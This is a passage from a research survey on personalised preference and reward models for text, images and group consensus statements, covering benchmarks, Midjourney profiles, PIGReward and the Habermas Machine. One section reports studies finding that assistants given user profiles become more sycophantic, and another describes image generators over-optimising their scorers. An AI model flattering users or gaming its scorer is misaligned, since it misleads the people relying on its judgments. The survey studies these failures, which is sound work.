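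This helps explain why models that had no information about the user still did better than chance. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 72.4% on questions about arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. GPT-5.1 got between 65% and 71%. In one example, the user had a problem at work, and one criterion was communication with a supervisor. A model could pick the answer that suggested talking to the boss because it was better advice. Simple classifiers given only features such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of" got 61% to 65%. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a shortcut based on style, but it is still well above chance and about as good as several of the scorers.

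When Gemini 3 Flash also received the user's real criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, though it had an advantage because Gemini had written the answers to meet or avoid those criteria. The difficulty therefore lies in working out what the user wants, since applying the criteria is easy. Giving general models ten of the user's earlier questions as raw text made them less accurate. Having a separate model first turn those questions into a list of probable criteria recovered the loss and often improved on the original result. This supports using a written profile, at least for judges that haven't learned to use a history directly.

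Ma and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that accuracy on their benchmark predicts a scorer's usefulness. They had six scorers each pick the best of 16 answers from a very small generator, and a language model then checked the picks against the user's criteria. The rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-16 results was 0.26. That is higher than the 0.09 for PersonalRewardBench, but with only six scorers, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about a third of the time. The least accurate scorer, at 49% to 59%, had the second-best results. None of the scorers saw a profile, so the test can't show whether a more accurate personal scorer would also pick better answers.

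### Words compared with hidden vectors

The most obvious advantage of a written profile is that people can read it. Ryan and colleagues sorted their Chatbot Arena personas by theme and found 93 that stressed analytical depth, 23 that mentioned rich storytelling and 8 that mentioned humour. A written persona can also move between systems, whereas a hidden vector works only with its own scorer. GPT-4o-mini made better predictions with prompts written by a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. A readable profile can still mislead people about how the judge works, because the judge may rely on the examples that come with it. One can check this by changing a line of the profile and seeing whether the verdicts change.

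A user can also correct a written profile. If it wrongly says "dislikes rhyme", the user can delete the line in a second, whereas changing a vector takes more comparisons. Such corrections help more when people know their own taste well. In a pilot with o3 on part of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues got 62.4% with no information about the user, 64.2% with the user's own description of the answers they wanted, and 64.0% with an inferred persona. Combining these with the user's ratings of what mattered to them gave 66.2%.

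Chen and colleagues compared what PRISM participants said mattered to them with the answers they rated highly. Participants who put creativity or factual accuracy first, for example, didn't consistently favour answers that scored higher on a text measure of that quality, though they tended to favour models that other people saw as strong in it. Requests about length were a better guide, since people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight. The paper also cites LiteraryTaste, in which 60 readers described their taste in reading and then each compared 100 pairs of creative texts. Their descriptions were of limited use for predicting which texts they chose. A specific request such as "fewer than 500 words" is therefore probably more useful in a profile than "values creativity".

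The two approaches need similar amounts of data from each user. P-GenRM uses three choices, and PAL needed about ten in its simplest test. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), a recent hidden-vector method, also sets aside some of each user's comparisons to infer their taste. Words have the advantage before a new user has made any comparisons, because the user can write a few lines instead. The table of results above also seems to favour words, but the evidence is inconclusive because the pooled scorer, which had neither words nor a vector for the user, also beat both PAL and the hidden-vector model.

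A vector can represent a taste that the user couldn't put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's taste is of this kind. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had received them, including votes, prizes and editors' decisions. For each of 42 tasks, they compared a model trained directly on the texts with one given only the texts' scores on written criteria. They used four methods to find criteria and estimated the value of any they had missed. Written criteria captured 61% to 85% of the predictable preference in creative writing, humour and peer review, and at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law.

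These figures cover only the taste that people share, because the analysis counts personal taste as part of the noise. A single reader might be able to put a larger or smaller part of their own taste into words. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled individual readers of fiction by how much weight each gave to measurable features of a text. The readers fell into two groups, with general readers mostly in one and literature students spread across both. At least some differences in literary taste therefore correspond to features that people can name.

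Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight a preference model gives to written criteria, the less it captures of the taste those criteria leave out. A profile of detailed rules could have the same effect. Adding a few of the user's past choices as examples, as SynthesizeMe does, is a sensible precaution because an example can show a quality that nobody has named.

### Objections to personal models

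A language model can write a convincing profile of someone even if it isn't true. PRISM participants had described in a sentence or two what they wanted from an assistant, so Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each persona strongly matched its user's description. With the largest model, 56.1% did. But 46% to 47% also matched the description of another participant chosen at random. Many of the personas evidently matched because they included statements that fit almost everyone, such as "values clear and accurate answers".

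Stereotypes are a related danger, especially if the model fills gaps from a user's age or nationality. Demographic details are also a poor substitute for a user's choices. On PRISM, the largest judge in Ryan and colleagues' study scored 53.9% with demographic details and 54.4% with no information about the user. Building profiles from some choices and testing them on others reduces both problems, though a handful of held-out choices is a weak test. There is some evidence that predictions need not be less accurate for unusual users. P-GenRM's average accuracy across its clusters of PRISM users was almost the same whether large clusters counted for more (65.3%) or all counted equally (65.2%), but accuracy for individual clusters ranged from 58% to 75%.

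Flattery is a more serious objection, because a model that predicts what someone will like may learn that people like to hear they are right. Several studies have looked for this in assistants that have a profile of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found more inappropriate agreement when the assistant had a memory profile, though not in every model. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation led seven of nine models to use more emotionally validating language towards people who described a personal conflict, but didn't systematically change whom the models blamed. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant will confirm a memory that isn't in its records.

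A profile might increase flattery because it describes the user specifically, or merely because it makes the conversation feel personal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates these explanations by testing assistants with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with a very different person's profile. These studies all tested assistants, so the same comparison would be worth running on a preference model.

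Part of the objection doesn't apply to fiction, because the system is meant to give readers the kind of story they enjoy and no fact is at stake. The danger remains when a writer wants an opinion on their own draft. A judge that knows the writer's taste may praise the draft simply for having the habits that the writer likes. A developer could use the profile only to choose what to read and leave it out for criticism. For assistants, Ryan and colleagues recommend separately checking each answer against fixed ethical guidelines.

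Profiles can also narrow what people see. Suppose a reader rejects two bad poems that happen to rhyme, and this is then recorded in the profile as "dislikes rhyme". Best-of-n will drop every rhymed poem, so the reader can never pick a good one and correct the profile. Ryan and colleagues cite research showing that recommender systems can influence people's opinions and may amplify extreme views. It is unknown whether taste profiles do the same. Most users in the tests had made fewer than 25 comparisons, and the researchers know of no public data that follows people over hundreds of conversations.

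One remedy is to show the reader some outputs that the profile didn't select. The reader's reactions to them could expose a mistake in the profile. The gains given earlier were 1.25 standard deviations for a good personal scorer and 0.53 for a poor pooled one, so using the pooled scorer's choice of poem one time in ten would lower the average gain by only 0.07.

A readable description of someone's taste is also a privacy risk. A stolen vector reveals little without its scorer, but anyone can read a paragraph that says a person seeks out stories about divorce or illness. P-GenRM adds another risk because it includes similar users' past choices in the input when it scores answers for somebody else. Preference agents offer some protection, since Shashidhar and colleagues designed the training to fit on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a user may own. The person's old emails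 could then stay on their own computer, provided that the large model that writes the training rules also runs there. Every request would still go to whichever company runs the large model, along with the finished rules.

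## Images scored by the crowd and by one user

Pictures test taste more directly than answers from chat assistants do. People can compare two pictures in a few seconds, so researchers have collected more than a million such choices. Most image scorers predict what people in general would pick, but a few try to learn what one person would pick.

### From votes to a score

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app its researchers built where people could generate pictures for their own use. A user types a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected picture with a new one and repeats this until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, this design held people's interest better and led to more agreement between them than showing four pictures or not allowing ties. By the time of the paper, 6,394 people had made 968,965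 choices.

The researchers trained a scorer, PickScore, on 583,747 of these choices. They started from CLIP, a pair of networks that do for text and pictures what MuLan does for text and music. The score for a picture and its prompt is

s = T × (t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₖvₖ)

The t's are CLIP's numbers for the prompt, the v's are its numbers for the picture, and T sets the scale. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss and counts a tie as half a win for each picture. The score initially measures only how well a picture fits its prompt, but after training it also reflects how attractive people find the picture. PickScore often chose a more attractive picture than CLIP did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less closely.

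The test used 500 held-out pairs, each with a different prompt. A scorer got one point for predicting the user's answer, and half a point if only the scorer or only the user called a tie. PickScore scored 70.5% and CLIP 60.8%. The baseline for guessing was 56.8% rather than 50%, probably because a scorer that calls every pair a tie gets half a point when the user had a favourite and a full point when the user also called a tie. If so, 68 of the 500 pairs were ties.

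Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it scored 70.5% and human judges scored 68.0%. But the difference is within the margin of error, which is about four points for each figure. The judges, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, also had to guess a stranger's choice without knowing what the stranger had in mind.

The researchers then used PickScore to choose the best of 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts. To get more variety, they used 20 versions of each prompt, some with additions such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning". People preferred PickScore's choice to a random one of the 100 pictures 82.0% of the time, and to a random picture from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time. The pictures made with additions therefore seem to have been worse on average, and PickScore did well partly by avoiding them.

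A win rate of 82% implies a correlation of about 0.49 between PickScore's scores and a person's taste, under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for best-of-n. The story scorer in LitBench had a correlation of about 0.06 in a similar test.

### More choices and larger scorers

Two other scorers appeared at about the same time as PickScore. ImageReward learned from 136,892 comparisons by crowdworkers, who followed written criteria. The first Human Preference Score, or HPS, learned from about 25,000 choices that its developers gathered from the Discord server of Stability AI, which makes image generators. A second version, HPSv2, used 798,000 choices by hired annotators.

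*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of compared pairs to 1.17 million. Its dataset, HPDv3, includes pictures from newer generators and high-quality photographs. Annotators qualified by matching professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs, and 9 to 19 annotators then judged each pair. The dataset also includes choices that Midjourney users had already made among their own pictures.

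HPSv3 uses a 7-billion-parameter model that processes text and pictures together. It gives each picture a bell curve instead of a single score, with a wider curve for greater uncertainty. If the centres of two curves are 2 apart and there is no uncertainty in either score, the better picture has an 88% chance of being preferred, as in the ordinary formula. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. Using curves instead of single scores raised accuracy on HPDv3 only from 76.3% to 76.9%. Most of the improvement came from the larger network, since a scorer built on CLIP and trained in the same way reached 63.5%.

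The strongest recent results on HPDv3 come from *HPSv3++* (2026), which adds about 200,000 choices between pictures from a newer generator, Qwen-Image.

| Scorer | Human choices | ImageReward's test | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 57.1% | 60.8% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 137,000 | 65.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| HPS | 25,000 | 61.2% | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 61.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
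| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 66.8% | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| HPSv3++ | About 200,000 more | 66.0% | 70.5% | 86.7% |

*Accuracy on three test sets. The last row comes from the HPSv3++ paper and the others from Ma and colleagues.*

On Pick-a-Pic, the 2026 scorer does no better than PickScore did in 2023. HPSv2 was trained on more choices than PickScore but did worse on this test, so it matters who made the choices as well as how many there were. The large gains are on HPDv3, which consists mainly of pairs on which the annotators clearly agreed. Dropping the disputed pairs removes careless answers, but also many of the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

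The ten-point rise on HPDv3 is hard to explain. It came from a second stage of training, which gave the scorer two more inputs: an estimate of how capable the picture's generator was, and how far that generator's training had gone. This stage also taught the scorer to spread out its scores for different pictures of the same prompt, but in a preliminary test this left accuracy unchanged at about 77.5%. Learning to recognise strong generators does not seem to explain the rise either, since a version with a fixed network that had learned to identify the generator reached only 77.8%.

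HPSv3++ also scored 79.1% on new pairs judged for appearance and 88.1% on pairs judged for how well they followed the prompt. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers had dropped every pair where HPSv3 and another model both disagreed with the annotator. This removed nearly a third of the original 309,000 pairs. On the remaining test pairs, HPSv3 was right 74.5% of the time for appearance and 73.3% for the prompt. If the researchers filtered the test pairs at the same rate as the rest, HPSv3 matched only about 53% and 48% of the annotators' choices before filtering.

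That is close to guessing. Many of the dropped choices may have been careless, but choosing was difficult because both pictures in each pair came from the same recent generator. Standard scorers also did little better than chance on the chat-model stories that experts had labelled.

### Training a generator on the score

*HPSv3++* also used its scorer to train three image generators with Flow-GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Like many music generators, these start from random noise and refine it step by step. Flow-GRPO adds some randomness to each step, so that training can make the steps that led to a good picture more likely.

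For each prompt, the generator makes eight pictures and the scorer rates them. The method compares each picture with the other seven:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the eight scores are 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 15. The average is 11 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the best picture has an advantage of 2.31 and the worst has an advantage of −1.15. Training makes the steps that produced the best picture more likely and those that produced the worst less likely, then moves to another prompt.

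The researchers trained Qwen-Image in this way once with HPSv3 and once with HPSv3++, then had 12 annotators compare the results on 100 prompts. Annotators preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. This is good evidence that HPSv3++ was the better scorer for training Qwen-Image, but the comparison doesn't measure how much either version improved on the original generator.

### Vivid colours and pictures that look alike

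The eight pictures for a prompt became more alike as training went on, and the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so eight nearly identical pictures whose scores differ by hundredths have as much influence as eight varied pictures whose scores differ by whole points. The smaller differences are more likely to be the scorer's mistakes.

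The standard deviation of HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67 during training. This wider spread can't help by itself, because the division in the formula above cancels it out, so any benefit must come from ranking the pictures more accurately.

Repeated selection can cause visible faults even without training. Ma and colleagues first used a scorer to choose the best of four generators for a prompt. They then generated a batch of pictures, kept the one with the highest score, partly covered it with noise, and had the generator produce the next batch from it. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this method builds each round on the last winner, so a fault that raises the score can grow. With PickScore, the pictures had oversaturated colours and details that didn't make sense together. Pictures chosen by HPSv3 suffered less from these faults, according to the researchers who built it, and people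 preferred them to ImageReward's choices 87% of the time.

Image generators have a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and higher values tend to make it more vivid. Kirstain and colleagues found that people using the app usually preferred pictures made at a setting of 9 to those made at 3. A scorer trained on these choices may overrate vividness, as text scorers can overrate length, which may explain the garish colours of over-optimised images.

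Such training can also give all of a generator's pictures the same style. In *Midjourney Personalization Flaws* (2024), Gwern describes a "Midjourney look" with many bright colours and a single figure in the centre, often a sexualised woman. He partly blames the raters. After many comparisons, he had to force himself not to pick the glossy, well-made picture that looked like all the others.

Gwern would rather train a generator so that its best picture out of 100 beats everyone else's, which can favour a generator whose typical picture is worse. Suppose generator A's pictures average 0.5 in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, and generator B's average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A random picture from A beats one from B 67% of the time. But the best of 100 averages 1.75 for A and 2.51 for B, so B is better for a user who selects carefully. Gwern admits that this goal is harder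 to train for. It also requires a scorer or a patient user to find the best picture.

### Midjourney's personal profiles

A short prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified. Until June 2024, Midjourney filled in the missing details based on the combined preferences of its community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. That month, it began letting users have them filled in based on their own taste instead.

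*“The” Midjourney model personalization guide* (Gülen, 2024) explains that users at first had to rank 200 pairs of pictures or "like" 200 pictures on the website. They could then add --p to a prompt to get pictures that suited their taste. Each profile has a short code that users can share. Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page for an earlier version, describes the --stylize control, which sets the strength of the effect from 0 to 1,000, with a default of 100.

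Personalised pictures may still suit the crowd's taste. In Gülen's examples, they had more vibrant colours and more dramatic lighting than the ordinary ones, so his choices may have been close to those of other users.

Midjourney rebuilt the system in December 2024, according to AlternativeTo's *Midjourney introduces a new moodboard feature & enhanced AI model customization*. Users could now keep several profiles, such as one for each project. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* said that a profile needed 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200. It would still improve with 2,000, but users should no longer need 10,000. They could also skip the ratings and upload a collection of pictures, called a moodboard, to guide the generator.

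A later update, Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates*, replaced the pairs with a scrolling list in which users click on pictures they like. Midjourney calls this faster, more accurate and less stressful, but gives no figures. A click in a list may carry less information than a choice between two pictures, because a user who doesn't click on a picture may have disliked it or just scrolled past it. The profile could still improve if users go through many more pictures.

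Personalisation has since become central to the product. When Midjourney announced a test release of version 8, it strongly encouraged people to use their profiles, even at the maximum strength of 1,000, while it was still working on the default style. *V8.1 Community Release Notes*, an unofficial guide, told users they had to unlock a profile before using version 8.1. According to Midjourney's *Using the Website*, profiles made for version 7 also work with version 8.2.

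Midjourney explains how to use a profile but not how the ratings change the generator. It may use a preference model, a list of numbers for each user, or something else.

### What one user got from 5,445 ratings

Gwern rated 5,445 pairs in about a week, before the system changed in December 2024. He saw a clear difference in his pictures, and the profile helped him get away from the usual Midjourney look. But he felt he gained very little after about the first 400 ratings. This is one person's impression, without a blind test like the one he ran on his folk tunes, but it roughly fits Midjourney's later statement that profiles are fairly stable by 200 ratings.

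He complained mainly about how the pairs were chosen. Many pictures were malformed, meaningless or mildly pornographic. Some appeared repeatedly, and most looked much alike. Yet a pair often combined two pictures with nothing in common, such as an abstract painting and a photograph of a swimsuit model.

Gwern wanted pairs of images that differed only in style, much as he had wanted folk tunes with the same opening. The argument for such pairs is more convincing for images, because the user's prompt already sets the subject and a profile mostly determines the style.

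He also wanted the system to show him pairs whose outcome it couldn't predict. If a model gives a 95% chance that he will pick a particular picture, his answer provides less than 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with a full bit when both pictures are equally likely. He guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons could give a better profile than he was getting from more than 1,500. This looks optimistic, because active selection has had mixed results in other studies.

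Gwern suspected that Midjourney was choosing pairs for its own purposes. The company does use ratings to improve its general model, as its *V8.1 Updates* shows for version 8.2. Improving that model calls for different pairs than learning one user's taste. Even if Gwern's past ratings already predict which image he would choose, the pair may still help Midjourney learn what the public likes.

One user who replied to him had ranked about 2,000 pictures and found most of them poor, but was surprised by how well the profile captured a taste for narrative detail that was hard to put into words. Another had just spent 90 minutes ranking pictures and felt the time was wasted. Gwern recommended ranking only enough pairs to activate the feature.

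### PIGReward: from past choices to written criteria

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduced PIGReward, which puts a user's taste into words. It consists of two models, each built on Qwen2-VL-7B. For each of the user's past choices, the first model writes an explanation of why the user might have preferred that picture. The second takes these explanations, a new prompt and two new pictures. It infers which criteria matter to this user, scores both pictures on each criterion, and picks the picture with the higher total.

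Suppose a user has picked a foggy harbour over a sunny one and a bare room over a cluttered one. The first model might explain these choices by a liking for muted light and simple compositions. For the prompt "a lighthouse", the second model might then produce these scores:

| Criterion | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Muted light | 8 | 4 |
| Simple composition | 7 | 5 |
| Match to the prompt | 8 | 9 |
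| Total | 23 | 18 |

*An invented example.*

PIGReward would pick A. For another user, whose past choices suggested a preference for bright colour, it would use different criteria and might pick B.

Lee and colleagues trained the first model on ordinary pairs from Pick-a-Pic. They had it write an explanation of why the preferred picture was better, then one of why the rejected picture was better, and used direct preference optimisation to train it to favour the first kind. They trained the second model on a few thousand assessments by GPT-4o, after discarding any with a wrong verdict, fewer than three criteria or a mistake in the addition.

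PIGReward's weak point is that its first model is given the user's choice of picture, so it can explain even an accidental one. SynthesizeMe tests its explanations on the user's other choices, but PIGReward passes its explanations to the second model without such a test.

### Testing PIGReward

Lee and colleagues also built a test set, PIGBench. They had GPT-4o expand each short, open-ended prompt into four versions that differed in style and content, and generated a picture from each version. They removed sets of pictures that were unlikely to divide opinion, which left 100 sets of four. Each participant ranked the pictures in 5 to 15 sets, which gave 75 user records.

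| Method | Uses past choices | Pick-a-Pic | PIP | PASTA | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | No | 51.0% | 49.6% | 68.4% | 51.9% |
| UnifiedReward | No | 48.5% | 37.5% | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| Untrained Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 61.5% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 46.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGReward | Yes | 63.8% | 77.8% | 75.4% | 84.9% |

*Accuracy, counting ties, from Lee and colleagues. UnifiedReward is a general judging model. PIP and PASTA are two other collections with user identifiers.*

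PIGReward did best on all four sets, with a large lead on PIGBench. However, nearly all the PIGBench percentages are multiples of 1/106, which suggests that the test has only about 106 pairs. With so few pairs, PIGReward's score has a margin of error of about seven points. PIGReward is probably better than the other methods, but how much better is uncertain.

PIGBench also gives personal models their best chance, because the researchers chose pictures that people would disagree about. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward beat its base model by only two points. Lee and colleagues say that Pick-a-Pic lacks distinct differences between users. That would fit PAL's results, since PAL could beat existing scorers on Pick-a-Pic while assuming that every user had the same taste.

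The results for ordinary scorers look too low. PickScore got 51.0% on Pick-a-Pic in this test, but 70.5% in its developers' test and 68.0% in the PAL study. When Lee and colleagues left out ties, HPSv2 got 6.65%, although guessing between two pictures would give 50%. Perhaps the test counted small differences in score as ties and marked them wrong. The studies used different pairs and scoring rules, but PIGReward's 63.8% is not evidence that it predicts these users' choices better than PickScore.

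Two other experiments support the method. PIGReward's accuracy rose steadily as the number of past choices increased from one to eight, so the user's history seems to matter. On PIGBench, accuracy was 56.9% when neither model had special training, 58.5% when only the second did, 70.8% when only the first did and 84.9% when both did. A further test could give PIGReward another person's choices, as Zhang and colleagues did with P-GenRM.

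PIGReward can also improve a user's prompts. A language model expands a short prompt in two ways, an image generator makes a picture from each version, and PIGReward predicts which picture the user would prefer. Direct preference optimisation then trains the language model to write prompts more like the one that produced that picture. The people who had ranked the PIGBench pictures preferred the results to pictures made from the original prompts and to pictures made with Promptist, a tool that rewrites prompts for general appeal. PIGReward's predictions also favoured the results, but this adds little evidence because the language model was trained on those predictions.

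### Midjourney and PIGReward compared

PIGReward needs 5 to 15 rankings of four pictures from the user, while Midjourney needs 40 ratings to start and about 200 for a stable profile. The difference in effort is smaller than these counts suggest, because each ranking contains six pairwise choices, so PIGReward's rankings provide 30 to 90 comparisons. Midjourney applies the finished profile while generating, so even the first picture suits the user better. PIGReward, like any judge that writes assessments, is slow at finding the best of 100 pictures. Training a prompt writer for the user avoids this, but takes more computing at the start.

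Like written profiles generally, PIGReward's is much easier to inspect than a Midjourney profile, which is only a code. A Midjourney user can adjust the profile's strength and compare pictures with and without it, but can't see what it has learned or correct an individual mistake. A moodboard is clearer because the user can see and change the pictures in it, but it leaves out what the user dislikes. Lee and colleagues criticise PIP for the same omission, since rejected pictures also carry information about taste.

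Neither system has strong evidence behind it. Midjourney gives no accuracy figures, so outsiders rely on users' impressions, while PIGReward's best result comes from about 106 pairs of pictures that its developers selected. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses a better design for testing personal scorers. It fits a scorer to each of the 631 people who made the most choices in Pick-a-Pic and tests it on 50 of that person's choices, which are held back from fitting. The margin of error for any one person is about 13 percentage points, but an average gain of about one point could be detected across all 31,550 choices.

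## Statements for a divided group

A personal scorer allows each user to get a different picture, but a council that consults residents about a new tax may need a single text that most of them can accept. A pooled model would rank the texts by how often they win comparisons, however much some residents dislike the winner. Personal models can instead predict how each member of the group would rate each text, and a rule can then combine the predictions.

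### From a written opinion to a predicted rating

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked participants political questions, such as whether Britain should lower its speed limits. Participants in groups of four or five each had five minutes to write an opinion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, used the opinions to draft statements that the group might agree on. Participants then rated the drafts from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

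The preference model takes the question, one person's opinion and a draft, and predicts how much that person would agree with the draft. The opinion serves the same purpose as a taste profile inferred from past choices, but the person writes it specifically about the question. For training, the researchers turned each participant's ratings into comparisons and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less, which left 10,434 comparisons. Participants had rated every draft twice, and the researchers excluded the third of participants whose two sets of ratings didn't match well.

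The finished system writes 16 drafts, scores each one for every participant and keeps the draft with the highest average. This is best-of-16 with a group's average in place of one person's score. The average belongs to a family of rules from welfare economics:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, and α sets how much the rule dislikes inequality. With α = 0, W is the plain average. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the least satisfied person matters. (At α = 1, one uses the geometric mean instead.)

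Participants preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning the generator on well-rated drafts, which raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about half. Selecting statements with the preference model raised those odds by another 13%, or by 30% on topics new to the system. Participants also preferred their favourite statement from the system to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time, though nobody had written those opinions to win agreement.

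A better test checked whether the statements suited the particular group. For some drafts, the researchers secretly left one or two people's opinions out of the input. Those people agreed with the drafts less than the others did, by 0.47 points, but rated their quality about the same. So agreement depended on whether the system had used a person's opinion, not just on how well the text was written.

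### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a fuller procedure around the same idea in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

Participants, usually in groups of five, each privately write an opinion. The generator writes 16 drafts, and a smaller preference model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this to produce several winners and shows them to the participants, who rank them. The same voting rule then picks the group's first statement from the participants' actual rankings.

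Everyone then writes a critique of that statement. The generator uses the opinions, the first statement and the critiques to write new drafts, which go through the predicted and real votes again. Finally, each participant chooses between the first statement and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time by majority. A draft that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. It also handles near-duplicates well, which matters because a generator's drafts are often similar. Suppose three of five participants want a compromise and the generator writes three almost identical versions of it. If people voted only for their favourite, the versions could get one vote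 each, and a rival draft could win with two. Under the Schulze method, each version beats the rival by three votes to two.

Rankings also avoid a problem with combining scores. Comparisons don't fix a score's zero point, so one participant's scores could all be too high compared with everyone else's. That wouldn't change which draft has the highest average, but it could change which one does best for the least satisfied person.

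### Three people and three drafts

Suppose a town asks whether to close its high street to cars. Ana and Ben want to close it, while Cal, who owns a shop there, doesn't. The preference model reads their opinions and predicts these scores:

| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cal | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close the street | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| B: Close it at weekends | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.3 | 6 |
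| C: Keep it open | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4.0 | 2 |

*An invented example.*

The predicted rankings are A, B, C for Ana and Ben, and C, B, A for Cal. Draft A is the majority's first choice. B would win under a voting rule that picks the draft with the fewest last places, since nobody ranks it last. B also has the highest average and minimum scores.

The Schulze method would choose A, because A beats each of the other drafts by two votes to one. If more than half of the group ranks the same draft first, the method always picks it, however much the rest dislike it. The minority can then change the result only by influencing what the drafts say. With 16 drafts, there will often be no majority favourite, and a compromise can win.

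The critiques give it a chance to do so. Cal might write that shops couldn't get deliveries, and the generator might then produce draft D, which closes the street but lets vans in before ten. If this fixes a problem that Ana had overlooked, she and Cal will both prefer D to A. Ana and Ben also prefer D to B and C, so D wins.

The choice of rule seems to have mattered less in practice. Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen by the average score, the product of the scores and the lowest score. No rule reliably beat the others by its own standard. They suggest this is because drafts with a high average also tended to satisfy the strongest dissenters. The unknown zero points may be another reason, since they make the lowest predicted score a poor guide to who is least satisfied.

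### What happened to the groups

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 participants from the UK. In one experiment, they compared it with human mediators in 75 groups of six. Each mediator was a randomly chosen member of the group who learned to write group statements and could earn a bonus for each one the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and the mediators' 44%.

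The mediators weren't professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after a correction for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative. The paper's summary also mentions higher perceived fairness, but the judges' ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

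In three other experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may favour whatever they see last, so the researchers ran a further test in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked these below the ones that used the critiques.

The researchers measured division by taking the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after the procedure. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the rise amounts to one such change in every five groups. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

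Agreement didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. They never talked to one another, so this result doesn't show that the machine is better than a conversation. Groups also moved closer together in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having any good mediator who consults people privately.

The researchers also measured how much weight minority views had in the statements. They converted each text into a list of numbers and found its position on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions would produce the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This fits the idea that critiques help the minority. Even so, the majority gained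 supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

Another 200 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, took part in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions. Agreement increased by a similar amount. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. A political slant in the language model could have caused such shifts. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction groups moved, but the estimate was positive (0.11, standard error 0.07), so a modest effect remains possible.

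### Several statements instead of one

Some disagreements have no good compromise. On abortion, for example, a statement everyone can accept may have almost no substance. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead produce a short list of statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the population.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The process first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest, so that even the least enthusiastic of its 20 supporters rates it as highly as possible. It assigns the statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, removes them and repeats the search among the remaining 80. If one statement must represent everybody, the process chooses the one whose lowest rating is highest.

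The process guarantees a property called balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people would all rate the same statement 5 or more, even one that nobody has written, then at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate 5 or more. The same holds with any other rating in place of 5.

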